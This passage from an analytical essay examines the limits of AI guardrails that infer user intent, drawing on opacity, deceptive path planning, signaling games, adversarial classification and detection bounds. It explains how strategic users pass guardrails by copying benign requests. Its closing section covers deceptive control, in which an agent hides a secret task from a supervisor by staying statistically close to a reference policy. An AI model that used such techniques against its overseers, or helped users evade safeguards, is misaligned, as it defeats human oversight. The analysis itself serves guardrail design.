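How much a coarser sensor helps the agent depends on what the sensor leaves out. In Keren and colleagues' delivery problems, worst-case distinctiveness averaged 1 step when the observer saw everything. It averaged 1.2 when the observer saw which truck, aircraft or package was involved but not what happened to it, and 13 when the observer saw the kind of action but not what it involved. In both restricted cases, the observer also missed some of the loading and unloading. For stacking blocks, the averages were 5.3, 6.1 and 8.5, in the same order. These averages cover only the problems that the planner solved in time, so small differences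 may not mean much, but the difference between 1.2 and 13 is probably too large to result from this alone. In deliveries, at least, knowing which objects an action involves reveals far more about the goal than knowing what kind of action it is.

### Every secret behavior has an innocent twin

Control engineers study a related property called opacity. Yin (2026), in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, surveys this work. The system moves from state to state through separate events, and an outside observer, whom the field calls the intruder, sees some of them. Some of the system's behaviors are secret. If P(s) stands for what the intruder sees of a behavior s, the system is opaque when

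for every secret behavior s, there is a non-secret behavior t with P(s) = P(t)

A k-ambiguous plan is a single way of acting that doesn't reveal the goal. Opacity is a much stronger condition, because a single revealing behavior anywhere in the system violates it. An AI system would be opaque with respect to harmful goals only if no harmful user, however careless, ever revealed their goal with certainty. Real systems are far from opaque, because some people announce what they are going to do. But this doesn't help a provider much against a strategic user, who needs only one way to pursue a harmful goal that looks the same as something an innocent user might do.

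The variants of opacity differ in when the intruder might learn the secret. Suppose a museum guard sees a colleague enter a storeroom that contains both cleaning supplies and a valuable painting. The guard can't tell whether a theft is under way, and if this is true of every theft, the museum has current-state opacity. When staff check the inventory at the end of the month and find the painting gone, they learn what the colleague was doing that day. The theft stayed hidden for some number of steps, K, which is K-step opacity. Infinite-step opacity would require that nobody ever find out.

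Yin also describes pre-opacity, under which the intruder can never predict a visit to a secret state a given number of steps ahead. This variant is especially relevant to guardrails, because a guardrail has to act before the user gets help.

All of these definitions depend on whether an observer can be certain that a behavior was harmful. A harmful behavior counts as hidden if a harmless one leaves the same trace, even if the harmless one is so rare that an observer who guessed harm would nearly always be right. The definitions don't measure how similar the traces of harmful and harmless users are overall, which is a separate, statistical question.

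### The order in which information comes out

In a conversation, people also choose the order in which they reveal things. *Deception, Delay, and Detection of Strategies* (Erdmann, 2019) shows why this matters with a bus tour of four islands. The bus goes from Hotel Island to Palace Island by way of Left Island, Right Island or both, and never crosses a bridge twice in the same direction, which allows six routes. Suppose it went from Hotel to Left, then to Right, then to Palace. If a tourist mentions the first and last crossings, a listener can infer the middle one. If the tourist describes the crossings in order, the listener has to hear all three, because the first two also fit a route that doubles back to Left.

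Erdmann's main results concern strategies, which are more general than routes. A strategy is a set of instructions of the form "at this state, take this action". It must never lead the agent in a loop, and the agent stops at any state that has no instruction. A strategy is maximal if adding any other action would make a loop possible. A graph of states and actions is fully controllable if, for every state, some strategy guarantees that the agent will stop there from any starting point.

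*Topology of Privacy* (Erdmann, 2017) proves a result about fully controllable graphs with n states, where n is more than 1. For each state, there is a maximal strategy ending there that the agent can disclose one action at a time, in a sequence that never lets an observer infer the next action from the earlier ones. The observer needs at least n − 1 actions to identify the strategy, and there are at least (n − 1)! such sequences. With ten states, that means at least nine actions and at least 362,880 sequences.

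The simplest example is a one-way ring of four states, from A to B to C to D and back to A. All four moves would make a loop, but any three make a maximal strategy, which ends at the state whose move is left out. Suppose the goal is D.

| Newly disclosed | Goals that remain possible |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | A, B, C, D |
| At A, go to B | B, C, D |
| At C, go to D | B, D |
| At B, go to C | D |

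Each disclosure rules out one state, and the observer needs all three disclosures. The agent can make them in any order, so there are 3! = 6 possible sequences.

The proof of the general theorem is topological. In the ring example, each move can be drawn as a corner of a tetrahedron, so that each maximal strategy is one of the four triangular faces. Knowing one corner leaves three possible faces, and knowing two leaves the two faces that share the edge between them. The tetrahedron is hollow, and Erdmann proves that the strategies of any fully controllable graph surround a similar hole, which guarantees the long sequences.

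The 2017 theorem guarantees one suitable strategy per state, which may not be the one the agent wants to use. Erdmann later proved that every maximal strategy has at least one sequence of n − 1 or more disclosures, provided that the graph's uncertain actions either all have outcomes that follow fixed probabilities or all have outcomes that nobody can predict even statistically. The result can fail when a graph mixes the two kinds. One of Erdmann's examples has five states and a strategy with no sequence longer than three.

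### Knowing the strategy and knowing the goal

In the ring, an observer learns the strategy and the goal at the same moment, because only one maximal strategy ends at each state. Usually several do, and the observer can then learn the goal before the strategy. Erdmann adds two unpredictable moves to the ring, one from A to C or D and one from B to A or C. There are now five maximal strategies, and two of them end at D. Only those two include the unpredictable move from A, because with any other goal, that move could cause a loop or would start at the goal itself. An agent that discloses this move first gives away the goal, though the observer still doesn't know which of the two strategies the agent is following. If the agent first discloses the moves from B to C and from C to D, both A and D remain possible goals.

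For a guardrail, a thief's goal matters more than which of several methods the thief plans to use. A separate lemma in Erdmann's 2017 report covers uncertainty about the goal. For any goal in a fully controllable graph with n states, there are n − 1 actions, one for each of the other states. These can be disclosed in an order such that every state whose action is still undisclosed could be the goal. With ten states, five goals remain possible after five disclosures, and the observer can't be sure until the ninth. The lemma guarantees only one such order, not (n − 1)! of them.

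These results are about disclosing a plan, and Erdmann warns that the order of disclosure need not match the order of execution. If a driver on the ring starts at C and wants to reach D, the driver makes one move and stops, and anyone watching knows the goal. A conversation is closer to disclosure, since a user can ask about the seventh step of a project before the second. But full controllability requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, and many real projects include steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

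The guarantees also assume that the observer doesn't know how the agent chooses what to reveal. If the agent on the ring always starts with the move that leads into its goal, anyone who knows this habit can identify the goal from one disclosure. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes the same weakness in k-ambiguous plans. An observer with a copy of the planner can run it once for each candidate goal and see which run reproduces the trace. The suggested remedy is for the agent to give the planner a goal chosen at random from a set of k that includes the real one. The resulting trace also fits the real goal, so the agent can produce it while following a plan that achieves that goal.

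In work on opacity, whether an innocent trace can hide a secret one that looks the same depends on whether the intruder knows the supervisor, the rule that blocks certain events to keep the secret. An intruder who knows the rule can dismiss any innocent trace that it would have blocked. Yin notes that opacity is much easier to achieve when the intruder doesn't know the rule.

### When the last step is out of sight

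A voter's choice stays secret because the voter marks the ballot in a booth. In an example from Erdmann, boat skippers arrange similar privacy for themselves. Boats traveling upriver from a marina to a fishing area can pass an island on either side. The current on one side is so strong that only boats with powerful motors can go up it, and skippers with such motors prefer to hide them from competitors. A skipper can keep the motor secret by taking the strong side only in fog and the mild side in clear weather.

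But hiding the revealing act isn't always enough. If someone knows that a boat is working its way to the fishing area and sees it come *down* the mild side, they can infer that it goes up the strong side at some point. The skipper also has to avoid any combination of visible acts that a boat with a weak motor couldn't produce. Erdmann adds that an observer can also mistake a weak boat for a strong one, because a weak boat that makes extra trips unseen could leave the same evidence. Similarly, a person with a harmless goal can look guilty if the observer doesn't know about something the person did elsewhere.

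A provider usually can't see what users do with its answers either. The maintainer of the payment program and the thief both ask for the program's flaws, receive a list and close the conversation. The provider sees neither the repair nor the break-ins at the shops. Both planning models can represent these unseen actions. Keren and colleagues use a null token for an action that the sensor misses, and Kulkarni and colleagues suggest a dummy observation that fits every possible action. In both models, the provider's final set of possible outcomes includes a repaired program, a series of break-ins and a list that nobody used.

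The thief's plan is therefore 2-ambiguous. The agent with the blocks had to make an unnecessary move to hide its goal, but the thief takes the most direct route available and doesn't have to lie. Similarly, if the cameras along a road stop at a fork, the footage fits both destinations equally well, however far the traveler has to go after that.

The thief's requests stay ambiguous only while they ask for help that a maintainer would also need. After getting the list, the maintainer might ask for patches, while the thief might want things that a maintainer has no use for. To stay ambiguous, the thief has to do without that help or get it somewhere else. This limits what a harmful user can ask for without revealing their goal, but it provides less protection when the two goals share more of the work.

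The evidence may still exist but be split among observers. The shops see the break-in but not the conversation that led to it, and the provider sees only the conversation. Yin's survey covers work on intruders who pool what they see, and a system that is opaque to each intruder alone may not be opaque to all of them together.

When an AI agent carries out the whole task on the provider's own systems, however, the provider's trace includes the step that achieves the goal. If a user has the agent find the flaws, break into a shop's systems and copy the records, the goal can stay hidden only for a while. The results about travelers on a map then apply again, including the risk that the provider recognizes the goal too late to stop anything. A strategic user can avoid revealing the goal by having the agent do only the part that both goals share and finishing the work elsewhere.

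Even a complete trace may not reveal the user's goal. A security tester hired by a shop and a thief might break into the shop's system with the same commands. The difference is whether the shop agreed to the break-in, and that agreement may be in a contract the provider has never seen.

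## When the observer expects to be deceived

An observer who knows that a traveler may be trying to mislead has little reason to trust a detour toward a false goal. The traveler, expecting this, may not bother with the detour, and then the observer could go back to trusting what it sees. Game theorists resolve this regress by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would do better by changing only its own. In the equilibria described here, detours toward false goals mostly stop working, but the traveler still benefits from ambiguity.

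### The Eater and the Mover

*The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023) studies a contest over two piles of bananas on a grid. The Mover is heading to one of the piles, and the Eater doesn't know which. On each turn, the Mover goes one cell up, down, left or right. The Eater sees the move and then eats one banana from either pile or half a banana from each. When the Mover reaches its real goal, the game ends and the Mover gets whatever is left there. The paper therefore measures deception by how few bananas the Eater takes from that pile, whatever the Eater believes.

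A move is ambiguous if it changes the distance to both piles by the same amount. It is explicit if it brings the Mover closer to one pile and farther from the other. Without diagonal moves, every move is either ambiguous or explicit.

The Eater has to choose one strategy without knowing which pile is real, and Rostobaya and colleagues assume that it is cautious. For each strategy, it compares how much it would eat from the first pile if that pile were real with how much it would eat from the second if that one were. It then chooses the strategy that makes the smaller amount as large as possible.

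In the equilibrium they found, the Mover takes a shortest path and makes all its ambiguous moves before any explicit ones. After an explicit move, the Eater eats from the pile that the Mover has just approached. After an ambiguous move, it calculates this total for each pile:

bananas eaten there so far + the Mover's remaining distance to it

The Eater may end up with little from a pile with a low total, so it eats from the pile with the lower total. If the totals are equal, it eats half a banana from each.

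Suppose the piles are four cells apart in the same row and the Mover starts four rows above their midpoint, six steps from each pile. Moves down are ambiguous until the Mover reaches the piles' row, and sideways moves are explicit. The table compares the cautious Eater with a trusting one. The trusting Eater eats from the pile that Masters and Sardina's location-based formula ranks first, and splits the banana if the piles tie.

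| Mover's path | Steps | Cautious Eater takes from the real pile | Trusting Eater takes from the real pile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four steps down, then two toward the real pile | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Two steps toward the real pile, then four down | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| One step toward the false pile, four down, then three toward the real pile | 8 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

An Eater who knew the real goal would take six bananas on a shortest path, so four ambiguous moves at the start save the Mover two. The feint toward the false pile works very well against the trusting Eater. Against the cautious Eater, it saves half a banana during the ambiguous moves, but the Mover then loses a whole banana on the extra explicit step needed to get back.

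Rostobaya and colleagues prove that moving toward the false goal never helps the Mover against their cautious Eater, because each step loses it one banana and later saves it at most one. In the terms used for deceptive paths, the Mover still gains from dissimulation, though not from simulation. In their example, it loses four bananas if it makes the ambiguous moves first, five if it makes explicit moves too early and six if it feints.

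This result depends on the Eater's caution, which sometimes gets it fewer bananas. Rostobaya and colleagues compare the cautious Eater with one who always splits the banana after an ambiguous move. From one starting cell, the splitting Eater gets seven bananas and the cautious one gets six if the second pile is real. If the first pile is real, the splitting Eater gets 1.5 and the cautious one gets 3. An Eater with good reason to expect the second pile to be real would do better to split, but they leave the case of an Eater who assigns probabilities to the piles to future work.

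Providers are usually closer to that case. They have some idea of how common harmful users are, and they serve so many people that the average result often matters more to them than the worst one. False trails are also easier to lay in a conversation, where a user can state a false purpose.

### What a free statement is worth

Economists study such statements with signaling games. A sender knows a fact about itself, called its type, and sends a message. A receiver sees the message and chooses an action that affects them both. Here the sender is the user, the type is the user's goal, and the receiver is the provider, which can help or refuse. A message is cheap talk if sending it does not itself lower the sender's payoff, it commits the sender to nothing, and it cannot be verified.

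Cheap talk can carry information when the two sides want similar things. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyze a sender who knows the value of some number and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reports only the range. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.)

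For example, suppose that a car needs anywhere from 0 to 10 hours of work, with every amount equally likely. The owner wants to pay for exactly the hours needed, while the mechanic, who knows that number, wants the owner to pay for one hour more. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the hours paid for and the hours they want paid for. The owner wouldn't believe an exact figure, but the mechanic can credibly say "under 3 hours" or "over 3 hours". The owner then pays for 1.5 or 6.5 hours, the averages of the two ranges. If the car needs exactly 3 hours, the mechanic would like the owner to pay for 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so the mechanic has no reason to prefer either message. If the mechanic wanted 2.5 extra hours or more, the owner couldn't learn anything from any message.

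Under some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel show that messages are more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. A guardrail can't rely on that similarity, because the thief and the maintainer both want to find the payment program's flaws, and both would rather get help than a refusal. If one explanation got more help than another, both would give it, so it wouldn't distinguish them.

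A provider can easily give such an explanation too much weight, because it may have been good evidence before anyone had a reason to fake it. Suppose that 1 percent of users are harmful, and that 60 percent of harmless users but only 6 percent of harmful ones mention, unprompted, that they own the code they are asking about. Only about 0.1 percent of the people who mention it are harmful. A provider that notices this might start requiring the statement. Once everyone knows about the requirement, everyone makes the statement, and 1 percent of the people who make it are harmful, the same as among all users. The requirement still stops people who don't know about it, but the statement no longer helps the provider tell harmful users from harmless ones.

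*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Messages can also be informative if they are harder to send for people who would use them to deceive. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) applied this idea to education and hiring, where it requires a signal that costs productive workers less than unproductive ones (LSE lecture notes, *Signaling and Screening*, 2009).

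Suppose employers would pay productive workers 2 and unproductive workers 1 if they could tell them apart. A unit of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive one 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, a productive worker who gets the education keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would earn without it. An unproductive worker would keep only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they are better off without it. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect, which is why the notes mention an infinite number of equilibria.

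In a separating equilibrium, different types of sender behave differently, so the receiver can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, and the receiver learns nothing from it. A thief can type an explanation about as easily as a maintainer can, so typed explanations tend to produce pooling, whereas verified identity may be considerably harder for a thief to provide.

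### Help everyone or refuse everyone

Suppose that harmful and harmless users pool completely, that 1 percent of users are harmful, and that the provider can only help or refuse. Helping a harmless user is worth 1 and helping a harmful one costs 50. Refusing is worth nothing either way. On average, helping a user is then worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49

so the provider should help everyone. The decision rule for guardrails gives the same answer, since the threshold for refusing is 1/(1 + 50), or 1 in 51, and each user's probability of being harmful is only 1 in 100.

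If helping a harmful user does 200 units of harm, the average value of helping is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01. The threshold falls to 1 in 201, every user is above it, and the provider should refuse everyone. The best policy switches abruptly when the harm passes 99, even though the users are the same. This is a problem for a provider whose estimate of the harm could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

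A provider that could always identify users' goals would gain 0.99 per user in both cases. With pooling, the provider therefore loses about half of that gain when the harm is 50 and all of it when the harm is 200.

Even a provider that should help everyone in the pool still has to pay attention to what they request. If it helped with every request, the thief could ask directly for help with the break-in.

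### The spy and the spammer

Full pooling requires that a harmful user lose nothing by behaving like a harmless one. But a thief may have to choose between looking harmless and getting the most useful help.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio model this choice in *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012). A network intruder is either a spy, who wants to attack a file server that holds sensitive data, or a spammer, who mostly attacks the mail server but sometimes hits the file server at random. Of the two, only the spy acts strategically. The defender counts attacks on the file server over a fixed number of time slots and flags the intruder as a spy if the count reaches a threshold. The spy gains from every attack but is penalized if flagged. The defender's payoff is the negative of the spy's, minus a penalty for flagging a spammer.

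If the threshold were always five, the spy would attack four times. The defender would then prefer a threshold of four, the spy would switch to three attacks, and so on. In most cases of interest, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, so both sides have to randomize.

One example has seven time slots. The spammer hits the file server in each slot with probability 0.1, and the intruder is a spy with probability 0.2. Each attack is worth 1 to the spy, the penalty is 15, and a false alarm reduces the defender's payoff by 23. In equilibrium, the defender uses each threshold from two to seven with probability 1/15. The remaining 60 percent of the time, it flags nobody, however many attacks it sees.

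Each attack after the first gains the spy 1 but also raises the probability of the penalty of 15 by 1/15, so the expected penalty rises by 15 × 1/15 = 1. The spy's expected net gain is therefore 1 for any number of attacks from one to seven. With no defender, seven attacks would gain it 7.

The spy randomizes too. For any number of attacks k that the defender flags some of the time but not always,

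P(spy attacks k times) = ((1 − p) / p) × (false-alarm cost / penalty) × P(spammer attacks k times)

where p is the prior probability that the intruder is a spy. The spy imitates the spammer but leaves out the lowest, least rewarding counts. In the example, the spammer hits the file server at most once in 85 percent of cases. The spy attacks twice with probability 0.76, three times with probability 0.14 and once with probability 0.08.

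A defender who sees two, three or six attacks should assign the same probability, 0.605, to the intruder being a spy. This equals 23/(23 + 15), the false-alarm penalty divided by the sum of that penalty and the value of catching a spy. At this probability, the defender does equally well by flagging the intruder or letting it go. The spy chooses each number of attacks just often enough to keep the probability there, so within this range a higher count is no more suspicious than a lower one.

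With these strategies, the defender has a hit rate of only 7 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, yet the spy makes about two attacks on average instead of seven. A low hit rate may therefore mean that a safeguard is deterring people, and a provider that measures only how many harmful users it catches would miss this effect.

When spies are common, the defender becomes much harsher. In a second example, 80 percent of intruders are spies, and the penalty and the false-alarm cost are both 10. The defender flags each intruder 30 percent of the time, even those who never touched the file server.

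*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) extends the model to any finite set of behaviors and any rule for classifying them. It shows that the defender can do just as well using only rules that rank behaviors by their value to an attacker and flag everything above a threshold. For a guardrail, this would mean scoring a request by how useful it is to an attacker rather than how odd it looks. Attackers again copy normal users, but mainly in the behaviors most valuable to them.

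An important limit of the model is its assumption that the attacker keeps the reward even if the defender flags the attack. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit a spam filter, because nobody reads a message that the filter removes. It does fit a malicious app that has already made money by the time the store takes it down. The model is therefore closer to a provider that reviews conversations afterward and closes accounts than to one that refuses on the spot. Random refusals would probably also work badly without a penalty, because the user could try again.

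### Observers who learn or intervene

The defender in this game already knows how spies and spammers behave. Cao and colleagues instead started with a neural network observer trained only on honest agents, which took direct paths across maps with five candidate goals. The observer then kept learning over 400 rounds. In each round, it predicted the goal from the first 40 to 60 percent of an agent's path. It then received the whole path and the real goal and updated itself, while the agent received the observer's prediction.

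An agent that used Liu and colleagues' ambiguous paths deceived the observer well at first. But its paths hardly changed, and by the last round the observer recognized its goal early. Another agent adjusted its strategy after every round but also became less deceptive, because it was always preparing for the observer it had just faced. Cao and colleagues' own agent makes a further correction every two rounds to anticipate how the observer will change. Throughout, the observer assigned a lower probability to this agent's real goal than to any other agent's, though its paths were slightly longer.

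In a further test, pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever goal the observer considered most likely. They caught every kind of agent more often after the observer had learned for 400 rounds than after 50, although the capture rate rose most slowly for the agent that anticipated the observer.

A provider would find it harder to learn this way because it rarely finds out a user's real goal, while Cao and colleagues' observer found it out after every round. The user also has less information, since a refusal reveals much less than a list of probabilities, but the user at least knows right away whether a request succeeded.

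*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) lets the observer put an obstacle at one of several points on a map. The observer chooses the point that it expects to lengthen the agent's journey most, but it forms its beliefs naively. The agent can therefore feint toward one passage, wait for the observer to block that passage, and take the short route that is still open. The cautious Eater, by contrast, resisted feints because it protected itself against both possible goals.

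Deception made the most difference during what Suttle and colleagues call the critical deception window, when the agent's position strongly affects the observer's beliefs and an obstacle strongly affects the length of the journey. The window ran from step 1 to step 5 on one map and from step 19 to step 30 on another. On the first map, their methods led to shorter journeys in this window than methods designed for passive observers. On the second, their methods did better than the older feinting method throughout the window, but an older ambiguity method did better than theirs after step 26. Within the window, their methods matched or beat a planner that prepares for the worst possible obstacle on both maps. Outside the window, the results were mixed.

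The older methods also wasted steps hiding the real goal among candidates that no obstacle could affect. Similarly, a strategic user gains from confusing a guardrail about their purpose only if the provider would answer differently depending on that purpose and the user still needs the answer.

### Users who are not playing a game

Few AI users have worked out strategies like these. Some harmful users state their goal openly, some give up after one refusal, and hardly any know the base rate or how much a false alarm harms the provider. A guardrail that stops only unsophisticated users still prevents harm, a benefit missing from any analysis based on perfectly strategic opponents.

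But people can use a good strategy without working it out themselves, because someone who finds a way past a guardrail can tell others. Suppose a guardrail catches every careless harmful user and nobody who has learned a successful method. If 10 percent of the remaining careless users learn the method each month, the hit rate falls from 100 percent to 28 percent in a year. Something like this has happened in network security. Dritsoula and colleagues cite a study by Sommer and Paxson, who found that the most common pitfall for machine learning in practice was attackers adjusting their activity to avoid detection.

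The defender's equilibrium strategy also works when the attacker is unskilled. Dritsoula and colleagues show that it maximizes the defender's minimum payoff, so the defender does at least as well as in equilibrium whatever the attacker does. A defender might do better still by tuning its rule to careless attackers, but it would lose this guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the defender has the right figures for the costs and the base rate, which a provider can only estimate.

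Copied methods that depend on unusual wording will tend to stop working. If thousands of people use the same wording, the provider can learn to recognize it, much as Cao and colleagues' observer learned the paths that never changed. A thief who copies an ordinary maintainer's request avoids this problem, because the provider can't block that request without also refusing the maintainers.

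## The statistical limit on any intent detector

A harmful user doesn't have to imitate harmless users perfectly to get past a guardrail. If the traces of the two groups are similar, every possible detector makes some minimum number of mistakes, which can be calculated. This minimum is the same for a keyword filter, a language model and a panel of experts, as long as they all see the same trace.

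### The best that any detector can do

Suppose that everyone who asks about the payment program sends one of three requests.

| Request | Harmless users who send it | Harmful users who send it | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws and patches | 70% | 50% | 0.7 |
| Flaws only | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Flaws and a working attack | 5% | 20% | 4 |

A detector is, in effect, a choice of which traces to flag. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are how often harmful and harmless users produce those traces. The total variation distance between the two groups is the largest difference in probability that any set of traces can show, so it limits the detector's set too:

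hit rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

Here the distance is 0.20. A detector that flags the last two requests has a hit rate of 50 percent and a false alarm rate of 30 percent, a difference of 20 points. Flagging only the last request gives rates of 20 and 5 percent, a difference of 15 points. No choice of requests to flag gives a difference of more than 20 points. Adding chance to the rule doesn't raise this limit, because a detector that flags a trace only some of the time averages the results of fixed rules.

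*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies this inequality to software meant to detect AI-written essays. Better engineering can bring a detector closer to the limit but can't change it.

The same limit can describe errors. If the error sum is the false-alarm rate plus the share of harmful users whom the detector misses, then

error sum ≥ 1 − total variation distance

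The error sum is 0 for a perfect detector and 1 for a detector that flags nobody, flags everybody or decides by coin toss.

The best detector uses the likelihood ratio in the last column of the table, which is the probability of a trace from a harmful user divided by its probability from a harmless one. For any false-alarm rate a provider will accept, flagging the traces with the highest ratios first gives the most hits. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) describes as the optimal procedure for deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. A provider has only rough estimates of how harmful users behave, so a real detector will usually do worse.

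### Evidence from many conversations

Total variation distance is awkward to use when a provider sees many conversations from one user, because it doesn't add up in any simple way. KL divergence does. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the user is harmful:

KL = sum over all traces of P(trace | harmful) × ln[P(trace | harmful) / P(trace | harmless)]

The KL divergence is zero if the two groups behave identically, and infinite if harmful users sometimes do something that harmless users never do. For independent conversations, the total divergence is the number of conversations times the divergence for one conversation.

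A KL divergence of 0.02 per conversation is a weak signal. Suppose harmful users ask which flaw is most serious in 60 percent of their conversations, harmless users ask in 50 percent, and the two groups are otherwise alike. Then the KL divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02.

Two inequalities turn KL into a minimum number of mistakes:

Pinsker: error sum ≥ 1 − √(KL / 2)

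Bretagnolle-Huber: error sum ≥ ½ × exp(−KL)

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, compares Pinsker's inequality with the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality. Pinsker's gives the stronger lower bound on the detector's error when there is little evidence, but above a KL divergence of 2 that bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound is always above zero. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) gives versions of both inequalities for n independent observations, replacing KL with n times KL.

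The table applies them to a KL divergence of 0.02 per conversation. The last column shows what the best detector would achieve in the example with 60 and 50 percent.

| Conversations linked to one user | Total KL | Minimum error sum (Pinsker) | Minimum error sum (Bretagnolle-Huber) | Best detector in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
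| 200 | 4 | None | 0.009 | 0.15 |

With one conversation, the best detector is barely better than a coin. With 200, the inequalities permit an almost perfect one, but the best detector in the example still has an error sum of 0.15. A low minimum therefore doesn't mean that good detection is possible. (*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the factor of ½ to about 0.69, which raises the 0.009 only to 0.013.)

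If the provider can't link the conversations, it has to judge each one as if it were the user's first, so the error sum for each conversation stays at least 0.90.

A provider could also keep watching a user until it had enough evidence. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, uses a standard result about this kind of test in a study of people who try to copy a company's model by collecting its answers through many accounts. The average wait is about

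ln(1 / false-alarm rate) / KL

observations. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a KL of 0.02, that is 4.6/0.02, or about 230 conversations. A user who imitates well enough to halve the KL doubles the wait. Imperfect imitation therefore only delays detection, but a thief who needs three conversations will be long gone.

### Harmless users who look harmful every time

These figures assume that all harmless users behave alike. But a security tester may send requests like a thief's in every conversation, and linking 200 of those conversations would only make the detector more likely to flag the tester.

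If a share s of harmless users behave exactly like harmful ones, a detector must flag them just as often, so its false-alarm rate is at least s times its hit rate. For example, if 5 percent of harmless users are testers who behave this way and the provider accepts a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it can catch at most 20 percent of harmful users. Observing more conversations doesn't raise this limit. Khilar proves a version of this result for groups of accounts, and notes that a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks like someone copying the model.

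Garland extends the result to people who are only close to the harmful pattern. If a share s of harmless people are within a total variation distance d of it, then

false-alarm rate ≥ s × (hit rate − d)

In Garland's example, 10 percent of students have writing that is within 0.05 of AI output. A detector that catches 80 percent of AI-written essays must wrongly flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5 percent of honest students. The 10 percent and 0.05 figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either directly.

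The limit is much tighter if the institution wants to protect every individual. If no honest student may face more than a 1 percent risk of a false accusation, and the student whose writing is closest to AI output is 0.05 away from it, the detector can catch at most 1 + 5 = 6 percent of AI-written essays. A provider that gave security testers the same guarantee would catch very few thieves who write like testers.

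A provider that looked only at averages could miss this problem, because most harmless users want help with something like a recipe or a cover letter, and any detector can tell them from a thief. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) studies detectors that read a language model's internal states. It finds that a detector can separate harmful from harmless requests well in general and still block legitimate work on the same topics as the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests can then block more legitimate ones.

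### When harmful users are rare

When few users are harmful, even a detector far more accurate than the people who watched the simulated robots can flag mostly harmless users. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector flags 90 percent of harmful users and 1 percent of harmless ones. Among a million users, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged users, or about 0.9 percent, are harmful.

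In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after a flag = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

The flag multiplies the odds that a user is harmful by 90, but those odds started at 1 to 9,999. For half of the flagged users to be harmful, the detector would have to keep its 90 percent hit rate and cut its false alarm rate to about 0.009 percent.

The error sum hardly registers this difference, since it is 0.11 for the first detector and 0.10 for the second. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) makes the general point that a total variation argument depends on the two error rates only through their sum, and it uses separate KL requirements instead. One such requirement follows from the fact that sorting traces into two piles, flagged and unflagged, can only lose information. If a is the hit rate and b is the false-alarm rate, then

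total KL ≥ a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

This is 3.8 for the first detector and 8.1 for the second. At 0.02 per conversation, the first needs at least 190 conversations and the second about 400, although their error sums are almost the same.

A second, independent flag would help a lot. Of the million users, 81 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones would get both flags, so 45 percent of the users flagged twice would be harmful. But the second flag is seldom independent, because whatever made a tester look like a thief the first time will probably do so again.

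Whether 0.9 percent is too low depends on what the provider does with the flag. By the decision rule for guardrails, refusing flagged users makes sense if helping a harmful one is more than 111 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That is plausible for help with a very dangerous weapon. Reporting flagged users to the police is hard to justify, because 111 innocent people would be reported for every guilty one.

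The detectors in Khilar's experiments had trouble even at base rates well above this one. On a public log of chatbot conversations, no detector both kept false alarms near the promised rate and caught most campaigns when the copier's accounts were 2.5 percent of the total or less.

### Agents that minimize the evidence

A detector flags traces with a high likelihood ratio, so an agent that knows this can try to reach its goal while keeping the ratio as low as possible. Engineers call this deceptive control. In *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control*, Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2019) consider a supervisor who gives an agent a reference policy, which sets the probability of each action in each state. The agent secretly has another task and looks for the policy with the lowest KL divergence from the reference that still achieves this task with at least a chosen probability.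 Karabag and colleagues show that finding this policy is a convex optimization problem, which a computer can solve efficiently.

In their simplest example, an agent that follows the reference policy reaches the deceptive agent's target state by chance 10 percent of the time. If the deceptive agent goes there every time, its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. If it only needs to get there 20 percent of the time, it can follow the reference policy with probability 0.89 and otherwise go straight to the target, which lowers the KL divergence to 0.04. An agent that needs to succeed only a little more often than chance can therefore be very hard to detect.

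Patil, Karabag and colleagues (2023), in *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach*, let the agent trade its own costs against detection. The agent minimizes

expected cost + λ × KL

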